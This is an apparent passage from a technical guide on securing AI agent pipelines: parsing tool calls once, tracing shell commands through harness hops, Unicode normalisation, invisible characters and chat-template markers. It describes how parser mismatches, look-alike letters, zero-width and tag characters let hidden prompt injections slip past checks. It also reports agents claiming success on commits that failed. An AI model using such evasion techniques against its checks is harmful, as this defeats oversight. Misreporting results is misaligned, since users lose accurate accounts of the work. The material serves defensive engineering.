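1. Wait until the arguments are complete, then parse them once. Parse any argument that itself contains JSON text at the same time.
2. Keep only the fields in the schema that the operator approved, at every level of nesting.
3. Fill in that schema's default values.
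4. Run the check on the resulting object. A filter that needs text should search a new text version of this object instead of the original bytes.
5. Pass the object to the executor. If the executor runs in another process, write the object in canonical form and seal it together with the call's ID.
6. Have the executor verify the seal before parsing, run the call only under that ID, and seal the result with the same ID. The harness gives the model only results whose seal matches a call.
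7. Log the call that ran.

The second half of step 1 is easy to overlook. In the survey, 24 tools on six servers asked for JSON text inside a string, which the server would parse later. Models copy such text almost word for word. When researchers asked models to copy a settings object that contained a repeated name, the models kept the repetition in 81 of 86 calls. In the trials where the researchers could see the raw output, no model wrote a repeated name into the call itself. So the outer object is unlikely to contain repeated names when it reaches the harness, but a string inside it may.

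Step 2 changes the call without telling the model. If the model included an undeclared field for a good reason, the call runs without it and the user may get the wrong result. A stricter option is to set `additionalProperties` to false in the approved schema and deny any call with an undeclared field. In the study, this setting denied all 207 test calls with an added field. The model then receives an error it can correct, which seems preferable when a mistake would be hard to undo. The same reasoning supports denying calls with repeated field names, field names that differ only in case, or numbers that change when a program reads and rewrites them.

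Step 3 can fill in only the defaults that the schema declares. If the refund server defaults to dollars only in its code, the shared parse leaves the currency blank, so the shop still has to make currency a required field.

### Canonical form and the seal

When the executor runs in another process, it has to parse the call again, which is safe only if the bytes have just one possible interpretation. *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)* (RFC 8785), by Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, defines a suitable format. To produce it, a program removes the spaces between elements, writes strings and numbers as JavaScript would, sorts the fields by name at every level, and encodes the result in UTF-8. The format preserves the order of arrays and forbids repeated field names in the same object. For example, `{"b": 4.50, "a": 2e-3}` becomes `{"a":0.002,"b":4.5}`.

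Rundgren and colleagues designed the scheme for digital signatures. A message can travel in its original form while the sender and receiver each compute the canonical version. The specification also allows sending the canonical bytes themselves, which is simpler for a tool call because later components then have no original to reread. The scheme is an informational document, not an internet standard, but it has several open-source implementations.

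The scheme handles every number as double-precision floating point, which holds about 16 significant digits. A program that reads a longer number into that format rounds it, and the canonical form preserves the rounded value, so every later component uses the same wrong number. Rundgren and colleagues therefore have applications write such numbers as strings. The library must also leave those strings unchanged. Some libraries convert them when reading them, so that "055" comes back as "55" and the canonical bytes no longer match.

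The scheme also does not normalise Unicode text. Unicode can represent é as one character or as an e followed by an accent, and the canonical form keeps whichever version the input used. Two customer names can therefore look identical but have different bytes. "Decoding and normalising prompt text before the check" covers this problem.

The seal in steps 5 and 6 is a code that the check computes from the bytes and the call's ID, using a secret key it shares with the executor. If anyone without the key alters the bytes, the code no longer matches and the executor rejects the call. Including the ID prevents an approval for one call from being used for another. The seal can't stop someone who holds the key. It also can't stop an exact repeat of an approved call within the permitted time, unless the executor records the calls it has already run. Refunds need that record because a repeat would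 pay the customer twice.

### Defences that leave a second parse

Strict validation is a poor substitute for parsing once. *JSON Schema* (2026), an IETF draft, requires a validator to return the same result for equivalent JSON values, however they are written in the text. The validator therefore checks values that a parser has already produced. If that parser discarded one of two entries with the same name, the validator can't detect the loss, and the executor may use the discarded entry.

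Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz tested this with 7,412 inputs that combined unusual names, values and numbers. Their check kept the first copy of a repeated name, and their executor kept the last. With no defence, 361 of the inputs made the executor run an action that the check had not approved, and with strict validation, 352 still did.

Parsing once at the check and then forwarding the original bytes stopped none of the 361. A gateway that inspects calls but forwards them unchanged works this way. Even if the check parses the message correctly, the executor parses it again, and that second parse determines what happens.

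Another option is to parse the bytes with two parsers and refuse the call if the results differ. This works only when the two parsers disagree on the input. In one test, a comparison caught repeated names but missed the null-character problem, because both parsers handled null characters the same way. Replacing one parser with the faulty decoder exposed the problem. However, the comparison missed names that differed only in case when the researchers paired that decoder with a check that also ignored case. The comparison is most useful if one of the parsers is the executor's own, in the same version and with the same settings, but a builder who can arrange that can usually have the validator and executor share the parsed object instead. Comparing parsers also doesn't help a filter that reads raw text, since both parsers decode escapes correctly and agree.

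A provider's strict mode is worth using because it prevents missing fields, but it controls only what the model generates. It does not stop a gateway from rewriting the call later or a server from changing its schema.

### Results and limits of the shared parse

None of the 7,412 crafted inputs got past the shared parse, which the researchers tested on six pairs of checks and executors. It also blocked none of the 1,120 ordinary calls from the commercial models, and it filled in the default that 200 of those calls had left out. The first result follows largely from the design, since an executor that runs the object the check examined has no other reading to run. The researchers learned more by removing one part of the procedure at a time:

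| Part removed | What then got through |
|---|---|
| Dropping undeclared fields | 48 of 7,412 inputs, with the faulty decoder from the second MCP advisory |
| Dropping them below the top level | 48 of 7,412 nested inputs, with the same decoder |
| Parsing JSON text inside arguments | 100 to 148 of 7,412 inputs placed inside a string, depending on the decoder |
| The seal | Changes made between the check and the executor, on five of six executors |

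How results were matched to calls also affected whether denied actions ran. The researchers built responses containing an allowed call and a denied one, then repeated, swapped or removed the IDs. The denied action ran in 10 of 18 runs without the shared parse and in none with it. Because the researchers wrote the ID lookup rules themselves, these figures don't show how often deployed software confuses calls.

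The implementation doesn't check types, so a builder still needs ordinary validation on the parsed object. It also can't follow schemas that offer alternatives through `oneOf` or `anyOf`. Only 2.0% of the surveyed tools used these or related keywords, but those tools were spread across 23.6% of the servers. The implementation parses JSON text inside an argument only if the operator has marked that argument. None of the surveyed schemas contained such marks, so someone has to read the tool descriptions and add them by hand.

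The 1,120 ordinary calls came from only four tools, so they are weak evidence that the shared parse would never interfere with more complicated ones. Outsiders also can't yet repeat the whole study, because Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz are withholding the names of several components until the nine private reports they sent to eight software projects are closed.

A company that doesn't run the tool server can't make the server verify a seal. The company can still parse the call once, check the result and send canonical JSON with every declared default filled in, which leaves much less room for the server's parser to interpret the call differently. The shared parse doesn't cover what the server does with an argument afterwards. Many tools insert arguments into a database query, a file path or a shell command, and the program that receives the result parses it again under different rules.

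## Following a shell command from the model to the shell

A *shell* is a program that runs typed commands, and many coding agents use one called Bash. A command sent to a shell is itself a short program. The shell interprets it to determine which other programs to start and what arguments to give them, so a check that reads only the command's text has to predict how the shell will interpret it.

### From text to arguments

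The POSIX standard for Unix-like systems, published by The Open Group (2024), sets out the order in which a shell processes a command. The shell breaks the text into words and operators, groups them into commands, and expands each word, for example by replacing a variable's name with its value. It then connects any files the command reads from or writes to, and finally starts the program.

Suppose the online shop's agent wants to count the lines in a file called `sales report.csv`:

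```
report="sales report.csv"
wc -l $report
```

The shell replaces `$report` with the file's name. Because the variable has no quotation marks around it, the shell then splits the name at the space. The line-counting program, `wc`, receives three arguments (`-l`, `sales` and `report.csv`) and tries to open two files. If the agent writes `"$report"` instead, `wc` receives two arguments, `-l` and `sales report.csv`, and counts the lines in the right file. The shell removes the quotation marks before `wc` starts.

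According to the Bash manual page *Shell Expansions*, Bash replaces variables with their values, then splits the results into words, and removes quotes last. GNU also says that the variable `IFS` determines which characters the shell splits at. A check therefore needs the values of both `report` and `IFS` to determine how many files `wc -l $report` will open.

The shell replaces a wildcard such as `*.csv` with the list of matching files when the command runs, so the same text can refer to different files at different times. Command substitution runs a command and inserts its output into the text, so a check can't always expand a command to inspect its arguments without running part of it. The shell also executes each complete command before it parses the next one, so a line that defines an alias, which gives a word a new meaning, can change how the shell parses a later line.

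Weak checks on command text are common in released software. A June survey by Adversa AI found them in all but one of the agents it examined, according to SC Media's *Shell injection flaw found in 10 of 11 open-source AI agents* (2026). *Coding-Agenten* (Cornelißen, 2026) covers five security advisories published between 13 and 16 October 2026, two of which concern approval checks that interpret a command differently than the shell does.

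### Five hops and a way to observe them

The command can also change before the shell receives it. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, divide the path into five hops:

1. Tool serialisation: the harness writes the command into the arguments of a tool call.
2. Host wrapper: the harness puts the command into whatever it uses to start the shell, often a longer command line.
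3. Shell parse: the shell processes the text as described above.
4. Process interface: the operating system hands the arguments to the program.
5. Target parser: the program parses its own arguments.

They count a call as executing as intended if every hop receives the action that the model's text denotes under the tool's description. They ignore what the user or the model was trying to achieve, to separate errors on the path from errors by the model. The command with the unquoted `$report` meets this standard because the shell carries it out as written, even though it is a bad command.

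Yang and colleagues kept each harness's way of starting the shell but replaced the program at the end with one that only reports what it received. Rerunning the thousands of recorded commands would have been dangerous, since some of them delete or publish things. They then used the receiver's own parser to decide whether the action had changed. Comparing the strings would have been simpler but less accurate, because different strings can have the same meaning in a shell. In a sample labelled by human annotators, string comparison reported a change in 15 of 35 pairs whose meaning was the same.

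The main collection contains 47,828 shell calls that Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI, made on Windows. The calls come from 261 sessions that six developers at one company ran over 11 weeks. A second collection covers nine developers on a shared Linux machine over eight months, and two outside developers contributed further sessions on both operating systems.

Most shell commands are short and plain and reach the shell unchanged, so Yang and colleagues concentrated on *exposed calls*, which they selected by the text of the command before replaying any calls. A Bash call is exposed if it contains a heredoc (a block of text written inside the command), a pair of backslashes, or at least 1,000 characters. A call to PowerShell, Microsoft's shell, is exposed if it starts an external program with fixed arguments, at least one of which is empty or contains a double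 quote, a backslash or a space.

### What changed, and on which platform

Of the 11,982 exposed calls on Windows, 1,199 (10.0%) changed in the replay, or about 2.5% of all recorded calls. The table shows the main results by hop, along with some from other harnesses.

| How the harness starts the command | Hop that changes it | Changed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code through Git Bash, Windows | Host wrapper | 902 of 7,491 exposed calls (12.0%) |
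| Claude Code through PowerShell 5.1, Windows | Process interface | 125 of 2,407 exposed calls |
| Codex through PowerShell 5.1, Windows | Process interface | 172 of 2,084 exposed calls |
| Qwen Code through cmd.exe, Windows | Shell parse | 30 of 31 multi-line commands |
| Terminus-2 typing into an interactive Bash, Linux | Shell parse | 186 of 245 batches containing a tab or an exclamation mark that Bash could expand |
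| Several harnesses passing the command to the shell as an argument, Linux | None | 0 of 167,005 calls |

When Claude Code passes a command to Git Bash, a version of Bash for Windows, Git Bash's runtime merges pairs of backslashes into single ones and cuts the text off at roughly 8,000 characters. The cut commands failed with an error. The merged backslashes are more worrying. Of the 663 affected calls that ran before the researchers installed their repair, 535 (80.7%) carried out the wrong action without reporting an error. In the PowerShell cases, the damaged commands usually had a missing double quote inside a value or a different number of arguments.

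The 12.0% rate probably doesn't apply to other teams. All the exposed Bash calls came from 39 sessions, and in the outside developers' Windows sessions only 7 of 657 exposed calls changed, about 1%. How often an agent writes backslashes and long scripts depends heavily on the work. But 12.0% may be too low for the original team, because the replay used the shortest wrapper the harness generates. Some commands got through it but not through the longer wrapper used in their own session.

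On Linux, no call changed when the harness passed the command to the shell as one argument. The changes came from harnesses that first typed the command into an interactive session, escaped it, or split and rejoined it. Some harnesses also sent commands written for Bash to `/bin/sh`, which on some systems is a smaller shell called dash. Under dash, 72 commands in the test collections behaved differently, 45 of them without an error.

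Adding one parser to the path can make many working commands fail. *QuoteBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Bash commands that eight model configurations wrote for 56 small tasks. Each command ran with and without an extra layer of double quotes, as happens when a program forwards a command to a remote machine or a container. The extra layer lowered the success rate by 55.4 to 73.2 percentage points. Correct escaping at the point of insertion restored the original outcome in all 448 cases. Exit codes don't reliably reveal the problem, because between 23.4% and 47.0% of the failed commands returned a success code.

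### Errors that blame the model

When a changed call produces an error, the agent sees it reported as a mistake in its own text, even if that text was correct. Yang and colleagues found 426 calls in the Windows sessions that had failed with a Bash or Python parse error. They traced 306 of these failures to the path from the model to the shell and 84 to the model. The other 36 arose in another interpreter that the command had started. The agents recovered from 162 of the 306 by retrying, and each call that finally succeeded used 3.9 times as many tokens as a clean request.

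In a controlled test, 13 models had to make a Git commit with a message containing quotation marks. Their commands went through a PowerShell launch that alters such text. All 13 models wrote a correct command, but only 1 of 39 runs saved the intended message. In 19 of the other runs, the agent still reported success. As in the Envoy case, the log would not show what the program had received.

Warning the model about the extra parser only partly helps. In Li and colleagues' experiment, one sentence describing the extra layer let six of the eight configurations regain 30.4 to 60.7 points, but the rewritten commands failed more often on the direct path, by 28.6 to 64.3 points. Because commands adapted to one path will break on another, it makes more sense to repair the harness than to warn the model.

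### INTACT

INTACT, the repair by Yang and colleagues, intercepts each call before it reaches the host wrapper and sends it through a channel that the faulty hop doesn't parse. Adding more quotation marks would not be enough, because the next hop would process those too. When the researchers injected faults that changed 30 test calls, requoting every argument restored three of them. INTACT restored 17 and refused the other 13 because it had no safe channel for them.

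For Claude Code's Bash tool, INTACT writes the command to a file and has the shell read that file. For PowerShell, it can encode the whole script so that the wrapper passes it on unchanged, and it rewrites fixed arguments according to the rules of the program that will receive them. If the text can't be passed on unchanged, INTACT rejects the call and returns a message stating what did not run and why. For instance, it rejects multi-line commands for cmd.exe because cmd.exe stops at the first line break.

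The developers' company used INTACT in its daily work. The Claude Code version rerouted 3,577 calls, including all 227 that would otherwise have changed, and added a median of 4 milliseconds per call. Every rerouted call that ran matched what the model had written.

To test whether the repair also rescues failed tasks, the team replayed the agents' recorded actions with only the faulty hops repaired. Of the 173 failed tasks with a changed call, 137 (79.2%) now passed. None of the 187 without one passed, which is good evidence that the repair affects only the path. One PowerShell launch had two faulty hops, and the order of repair mattered. Fixing the wrapper alone rescued 31 of 69 tasks, fixing the process interface alone rescued none, and fixing both rescued all 69. The same researchers built the measurement, the benchmark and the repair, so an independent replication would be welcome. However,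 Li and colleagues had already found that running a command from a temporary script removes the damage at the wrapper.

INTACT makes the shell receive the text that the model wrote. If the harness applies its permission rules to that same text, the check and the shell at least start from the same string. The rules have to be applied to the original command, as they are in the Claude Code version, because the rewritten one might only tell the shell to load a file. INTACT doesn't address expansion, so it would deliver `wc -l $report` unchanged and `wc` would still look for two files.

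### Four designs, strongest first

The more of the shell's work a design removes, the less a check has to predict.

A typed tool removes the command text. The model calls `count_lines` with one field for the file name, and the builder can apply the shared parse to that field ("Parsing structured tool calls once"). The *OS Command Injection Defense Cheat Sheet*, a guide for developers, likewise recommends library functions instead of operating-system commands as its first choice.

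Agents may get less done with typed tools than with a shell. *Is Bash All You Need?* (Mak, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with either a shell or a catalogue of typed tools. With the shell, the models scored 21.8 to 24.5 points higher on tasks at a simulated software company and 4.8 to 7.4 points higher on professional analysis, and used 19% to 72% fewer tokens. The researchers wrote the 60 tools for the software company themselves, so a better catalogue might narrow the gap, but most builders will also write their own. Letting the models combine typed tools in a restricted program used fewer tokens than having them call the tools one by one, but scores stayed well below those with the shell.

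Some builders offer both typed tools and a shell. Xu, Saghir and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Is in the Interface*, added simple tools for searching, viewing and editing files to an agent that already had Bash. The agents solved about as many problems as before, but more consistently. For the weakest model, the measure of success across nine repeated attempts rose from 0.020 to 0.094. This is a good reason to add typed tools, but shell commands still need checking as long as the shell remains available.

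A typed tool fails if it builds a shell command internally. Yang and colleagues tested six MCP servers that pass a call to a shell as one string, and four changed at least one test value on Windows. The model can also fill in typed fields wrongly. In a small pilot by Li and colleagues, 11 of 36 programs built from typed operations failed, most often because the model had copied the markers around a text along with the text.

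The next option is an argument list, such as `["wc", "-l", "sales report.csv"]`. The harness starts the program directly, without a shell, so nothing expands or splits the file's name. On Linux, the check and the operating system can use the same list. But the model loses pipes (which feed one program's output into another), loops, wildcards and variables. In the shell-only runs by Mak and colleagues, 94.3% of shell calls on one benchmark and 96.5% on the other contained a feature of this kind. The harness would have to offer those operations as tools or have the model make several calls.

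An argument list offers little protection if one of the allowed programs is an interpreter. Python or Bash will run whatever code an argument contains, so the check must again analyze code. Windows also passes a program one string instead of a list. According to a comment on *Explain why it is recommended to pass args as a string*, in Python's issue tracker, Python joins the list using rules that cmd.exe does not share. Windows runs every batch file through cmd.exe, even if the developer never asked for a shell, and Sun, in *subprocess.Popen on a Windows batch file always acts as if shell=True*, sees no simple workaround. This affects ordinary work because popular developer tools such as npm start through batch files on Windows.

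If the agent needs a shell, the check can parse the command by that shell's rules and reject anything it can't resolve. It would allow `wc -l "sales report.csv"`, where every word is fixed. It would reject `wc -l $report` unless it could determine the variable's value. After a rejection, the model could resend the command with the filename written out. The check should also reject command substitutions whose output affects its decision, and constructs whose behaviour the POSIX standard leaves unspecified.

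This design leads to refused commands and needs steady maintenance, because the parser has to match the shell that will actually run, including its version and settings. *CARE* (2026) describes a check that unwraps nested commands before parsing them and denies those that are clearly dangerous. It sends doubtful ones to a language model, which in one example allowed a routine command that copied a finished build to a server. This reduces refusals, but the decision then depends on the model's judgement ("Judging an action by a model or from a summary"). The check also does not fully cover BusyBox, a compact set of Unix tools, because some of BusyBox's built-in commands behave differently from the standard ones.

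Even a perfect parser fails if something rewrites the command afterwards. Li and colleagues ran ShellCheck, a program that looks for mistakes in shell scripts, on the commands that broke only under their extra layer of quotes, and it flagged 34.6% of them. Each command was well formed on its own, and the fault arose in a later step. A builder who relies on a parser therefore also needs to launch the command in a way that leaves its text unchanged.

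A sandbox limits which files, network addresses and credentials a command can reach, however the shell interprets it. It removes none of the divergence, but it is the only one of the four that doesn't depend on anyone reading the command correctly, so it is worth adding to any of the others. Mak and colleagues recommend a shell-only agent only where a company can isolate what it runs. Setting up the isolation takes work, and tight limits will block legitimate jobs, such as downloading a software package. A sandbox also won't stop an agent that has permission to delete files in the reports folder from deleting `report.csv` instead of `sales report.csv` because of missing quotation marks.

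## Decoding and normalising prompt text before the check

Text for a prompt also passes through several programs before a model reads it. A customer's email, for example, arrives as bytes. Software turns the bytes into characters, places the characters in a conversation, and turns the conversation into tokens. A filter that runs early checks text that a later step may change.

Suppose the online shop sends every message about a "final sale" item to an employee. A customer copies the phrase from a PDF invoice, where the f and the i form a ligature. Unicode, the standard that gives each character a number, has a single character for this ligature, U+FB01. The shop's rule checks for the word "final" and finds no match, so the message goes to the agent. The model will probably read the ligature as "fi" and interpret the message correctly. If the shop rewrites the ligature as two letters before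 the check, the bytes `EF AC 81` become `66 69` and the rule matches.

### The order of operations

1. Decode the bytes into characters using one declared encoding, and reject bytes that are invalid in it.
2. Resolve escapes as many times as the format requires, and no more.
3. Normalise the Unicode text.
4. Remove, reject or display invisible characters. If this changes the text, go back to step 3.
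5. Run the check on the result.
6. Put that same text in the prompt.

Decoding comes first because the same bytes can stand for different characters. In Shift-JIS, an older Japanese encoding, one byte can be either a backslash or a yen sign depending on the conversion table, according to the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2025). A check that decoded the byte as a backslash might not recognise "¥9000" as an amount of money.

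A program has to decode escapes before it normalises the text, because escapes consist of ordinary letters, digits and punctuation, which normalisation leaves alone. If it normalises first, decoding can produce characters that still need normalising.

Repeating step 2 is a mistake because it can change what the customer wrote. A customer who asks how to display `&lt;` on a web page may send it in HTML as `&amp;lt;`. Decoding once restores `&lt;`, but decoding twice gives `<`. However, a language model can sometimes decode text itself, including base64, which writes arbitrary data in a small set of ordinary characters. AWS's *Protect your generative AI applications against encoding-based attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* warns that encoded content can appear in both prompts and outputs. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026), which concerns payments by AI agents, proposes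 decoding repeatedly until nothing changes and scanning the text at every level, but did not test this on nested encodings. A builder can do the extra decoding on copies for the scanner and keep the text from step 2 in the prompt.

Step 6 is easy to get wrong, because a gateway may clean a copy, check the copy and forward the original. The check on tool calls that parsed once and then forwarded the original bytes failed in the same way. Cleaning only the inputs that look suspicious is also risky. *STEGOGUARD-LM* (Dimgba and Williams, 2026) tested a program that rewrites model outputs to destroy hidden messages encoded in the choice of synonyms. The program prevented full recovery of 103 of 104 messages when it rewrote every output, but only one when a detector set to limit false alarms decided which outputs to rewrite. There was a reason to be selective, because rewriting prose can change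 its meaning. Unicode's basic normalisation preserves meaning and takes little compute, so a pipeline can apply it to every input.

### NFC and NFKC

Unicode can spell é as one character or as an e followed by a combining accent. The two spellings are *canonically equivalent*, which means they represent the same abstract character and should look and behave the same. But if the shop's list of blocked customers has "René" in one spelling and an order has it in the other, a byte comparison won't match them.

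Unicode Standard Annex 15 defines the normalisation forms that solve this problem. *Normalisation Form C* (NFC) splits characters into their canonical parts, puts any accents in a fixed order, and rejoins the parts where a combined character exists. Two canonically equivalent strings always have identical bytes in NFC. The shop should apply NFC to both the list and the order. For a tool call, it should do this before it computes the seal.

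*Normalisation Form KC* (NFKC) works in the same way but splits characters by *compatibility equivalence*, a weaker relation that also covers variants that may look different, such as ligatures, full-width letters, superscripts and fractions. For example, NFKC replaces the ligature in "ﬁnal" with an f and an i, whereas NFC keeps it.

NFKC can also change what a text means. It replaces ½ with a 1, a fraction slash and a 2, so 2½ metres looks like 21/2 metres. It also turns 10² into 102. The Unicode Consortium says programs must not apply NFKC blindly to arbitrary text, though they can use it more freely where only a restricted set of characters is allowed. The Consortium also suggests NFKC for loose matching.

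For ordinary messages, it therefore makes sense to send the model NFC text but run the check on both that text and an NFKC copy, blocking the message if either fails. Checking the copy catches the ligature, and the model still receives the right length of cloth. An order number or currency code can be converted to NFKC and passed on in that form. Normalising a file name in a tool call may select the wrong file, because two files on Linux can have names that differ only in how they encode an é.

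### Why normalising twice must change nothing more

The normalising function N should be *idempotent*, meaning that N(N(x)) = N(x) for every input x. A builder rarely knows whether the provider or a tool server will normalise the text again after the check. If the function isn't idempotent, a second pass could change the text, and the model may receive text that the check never examined.

All four Unicode normalisation forms are idempotent, but a pipeline that combines one with other steps may not be. For example, NFC doesn't change an e followed by a zero-width space and a combining acute accent, because the space separates the letter from the accent. If the next step deletes the space, a second run joins the e and the accent into é. Step 4 therefore returns to step 3.

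*DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026) describes a cleaning pipeline as idempotent, although it removes invisible characters after normalising. The pipeline avoids the problem with é by deleting accents, which would be a poor choice for a shop with French customers. The same problem can still occur in Korean, where the parts of a syllable also combine.

Joining two NFC strings can produce a string that is not in NFC, for example when the second begins with a combining accent. The full prompt may therefore not be normalised even if the harness normalises each message before joining them.

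If the harness uses NFC and a later component uses NFKC, the second pass will change the text, which is another reason to check an NFKC copy. Different Unicode versions give the same result only for characters that both define. The Unicode Consortium updated the annex to version 18 in August 2026, so libraries will differ for a while on the newest characters. Rejecting characters that the check's own library doesn't recognise avoids this mismatch.

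### Look-alike letters

Neither normalisation form merges letters from different alphabets. The Cyrillic а and the Latin a look the same in most fonts, but NFKC keeps them separate. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) applied NFKC to text before it reached a detector of AI-written text, and look-alike letters misled the detector 41% of the time, the same rate as without NFKC.

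Unicode Technical Standard 39, the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026), provides a way to compare such strings. It defines a *skeleton* for each string. For text without right-to-left characters, a program computes the skeleton as follows:

1. Split the characters into their canonical parts.
2. Remove characters that software normally ignores when displaying text.
3. Replace each remaining character with the representative of its group of look-alikes.
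4. Split into canonical parts again.

Two strings are *confusable* if their skeletons are equal. If a new supplier's name has the same skeleton as a registered supplier's name but different characters, the shop can ask an employee to check the name before paying.

The skeleton is for comparison only. It replaces the digit 1 with a lower-case l, so a model that received the skeleton of "11 mugs" would get two letters instead of the quantity. The skeleton mapping also differs from NFKC for some characters, as paultendo shows in *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*. For example, NFKC turns the long s of old printed books into an s, while the look-alike table turns it into an f, so "sail" could become "fail". A pipeline that uses both mappings has to apply them in a fixed order.

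The standard is also written mainly for identifiers such as domain and account names. The Unicode Consortium warns that some of the standard's tests will flag many legitimate strings in Latin or Cyrillic. Skeletons can change between Unicode versions, so any system that stores them has to recompute them after a Unicode update.

Look-alike characters can cause errors even without an attacker. Arabic and Persian keyboards produce different characters for the letters kaf and ya, and in some positions the two versions look the same. In *Structural Stress and Learned Helplessness in Afghanistan* (2026), a program searched survey answers in Dari, a variety of Persian, for keywords. Because of these letters, six columns of results contained only zeros. The program missed all 442 answers that mentioned school closures and raised no error.

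### Invisible characters that people need

It is tempting to delete every character that has no visible shape, but some of them are part of ordinary writing.

| Character | Ordinary use | Effect of deleting it |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-width non-joiner (U+200C) | Persian and Dari spelling | One Persian word changes from "a letter" to "names of" |
| Zero-width joiner (U+200D) | Joined emoji, Sinhala spelling | The emoji of a woman at a computer becomes a woman followed by a computer |
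| Tag characters (U+E0000 to U+E007F) | Flags of England, Scotland and Wales | All three flags become the same black flag |

The non-joiner keeps two letters from connecting in a script where they normally would. *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (2026) gives the standard spelling of "I go" as an example. *H-Net++* (2025) found the character in 89.2% of 2.32 million mostly formal Persian documents, and 38% of the Dari survey answers contained it. A filter that treats the non-joiner as a sign of an attack would therefore flag most formal Persian writing.

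Tag characters are a more serious risk. AWS's *Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling* explains that they began as invisible language markers but can now be used for prompt injection, since a model may read text that a person can't see. Embrace The Red's *Amazon Q Developer for VS Code Vulnerable to Invisible Prompt Injection* reports that Amazon's coding assistant failed to remove them. Its author knew of only one provider, OpenAI, that dealt with them before they reached the model, so a builder should handle them in the harness.

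Rejecting the input tells the sender that something is wrong and leaves the text unchanged. It suits order numbers, tool names and account numbers, which don't need invisible characters. By default, the Unicode Consortium restricts the zero-width joiner and non-joiner in security-sensitive identifiers. Applied to customer messages, the same rule would reject correctly spelled Persian that uses the non-joiner.

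**Stripping** invisible characters lets the conversation continue but can change a word without anyone noticing. Whether that matters depends on the text. *Institutional Books* (2026), a pipeline for cleaning scanned books, deletes the zero-width space but keeps both joiners because they carry meaning in Arabic, Persian and Indic scripts. *A Word-Level Digital Reader of the Prasthanatrayi with Sankara's Bhasya* (2026) deletes the joiners from its Sanskrit texts, where they only control the shape of letters. It applies the same normaliser to the dictionary and the on-screen text, so selecting a word finds the right entry. Pipelines can use different rules, as long as every component that compares text within a pipeline uses the same ones.

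**Displaying** means replacing the character with a visible code, such as `<U+200C>`. This is best for people who review messages, logs or generated code. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) recommends it for code, along with comparing the raw and cleaned text and recording whatever the cleaning removed. But a Persian sentence full of codes is hard to read, and a model that received it would get text the customer didn't write.

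For free text, it is usually best to allow invisible characters only in a short list of contexts. The harness can keep the non-joiner between letters that would otherwise connect, the joiner inside known emoji and the scripts that need it, and tag characters only in the exact sequences for the three flags. It can then reject or strip the rest. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026) likewise recommends filtering specific patterns instead of broad Unicode categories. It found that invisible text was more dangerous when models had tools, because they could use those tools to decode it.

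A Unicode category is a poor substitute for such a list. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) tested all 235 characters in Unicode's "Control" and "Format" categories. Only 130 were invisible in a terminal, a text document and a spreadsheet file, and others might be invisible in a different program. The list of contexts where Unicode's rules permit joiners also has gaps, since most of the permitted sequences in Tamil look the same with and without the joiner.

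### How much normalisation helps

*Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (Guo and Wei, 2026) reports the most relevant test for prompts. Guo and Wei built 6,200 pages in the style of social media, used five methods to hide instructions in some of them, and had several open models answer questions from the pages. For instructions hidden with zero-width characters, normalisation (NFKC and the removal of control characters) reduced the share that the models followed from 23.2% to 7.8%.

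Across all five methods, the average fell only from 24.9% to 21.3%. The other four used the page's markup and layout (see "Comparing what people see in a document with what the model reads"). Adding HTML cleaning and a requirement to cite sources lowered the average to 4.7%. Normalisation added less than 0.5% to the response time, but together with HTML cleaning it made search results slightly worse and reduced the share of questions the system could answer by about two percentage points. Zero-width and look-alike characters inside code samples accounted for 31% of the instructions that still succeeded, which is unsurprising because NFKC doesn't merge look-alikes from different alphabets.

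Other recent evaluations use detectors of AI-written text, so they measure how well cleaning repairs characters but not how a prompt filter would perform. In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, Shill and Nandi (2026) added zero-width characters to human-written and AI-written documents. One detector then labelled 98.5% of the human documents as AI-written, and cleaning returned that figure to 1.0%. Cleaning restored 97% of the documents byte for byte. The other 3% differed only because NFKC also changed characters that were in the original text.

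Look-alike letters were harder to repair. The full Unicode table removed 98.0% of the substitutions, while a table of 47 pairs chosen for this test removed 61.8%. But the full table also rewrote 15% of the clean documents and increased false alarms for four of the nine detectors. The small table rewrote 3% of the clean documents and did not increase false alarms for any detector. Shill and Nandi used only English documents, so either table could do more damage to text in other languages.

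In *NormDetect* (2026), a detector normally found 75.5% of AI-written documents, but look-alike letters reduced this to 4.2% and zero-width characters to 2.0%. Normalisation raised the rates to 56.3% and 62.0%, respectively, while false alarms stayed at 7 among 7,521 human-written documents. *NormDetect* also notes that a normalisation table applied unconditionally rewrites web addresses, code and names, any of which could end up in an agent's tool call.

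If the check is a trained classifier, the builder must also decide whether to normalise its training data. *DeBERTa-ConPara* found that doing so made the classifier worse, because it removed the altered examples the classifier could learn from. Training on raw text and normalising only in use worked better.

### The chat template

After the check, a *chat template* combines the developer's instructions, the customer's message and earlier replies into one sequence. Reserved tokens mark where each turn begins and ends. StruQ's filter, described earlier, deletes these tokens from incoming data.

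A customer may innocently paste a reserved turn marker, for example from a manual about language models. If the harness joins all the messages into one string and tokenises it with reserved markers enabled, the pasted marker produces the same token as a real one. The model then receives a turn that nobody sent, although the check parsed the customer's text as a single message.

The more reliable repair is to tokenise each message separately with recognition of reserved markers turned off, and have the template insert the reserved tokens directly. A pasted marker then becomes several ordinary tokens that spell it out. OpenAI's tokeniser library, tiktoken, raises an error by default when it finds a reserved marker in text. A string filter has to run after the last normalisation, because NFKC turns full-width punctuation into ordinary punctuation and can create a marker.

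When a builder uses a provider's API, the provider applies the template, so the builder should send each message in its own field. The builder should never write a template by hand inside a message, because that relies on behaviour the provider ought to prevent.

### Image resizing

Images go through a similar conversion, as many systems shrink large ones before a model receives them. Suppose a customer sends a photograph of a teapot that is 4,000 by 3,000 pixels, and the harness reduces it to 1,000 by 750. The simplest method keeps one pixel from each block of 16. An employee who looks at the original may see a fine crack in the glaze that is missing from the image the model receives.

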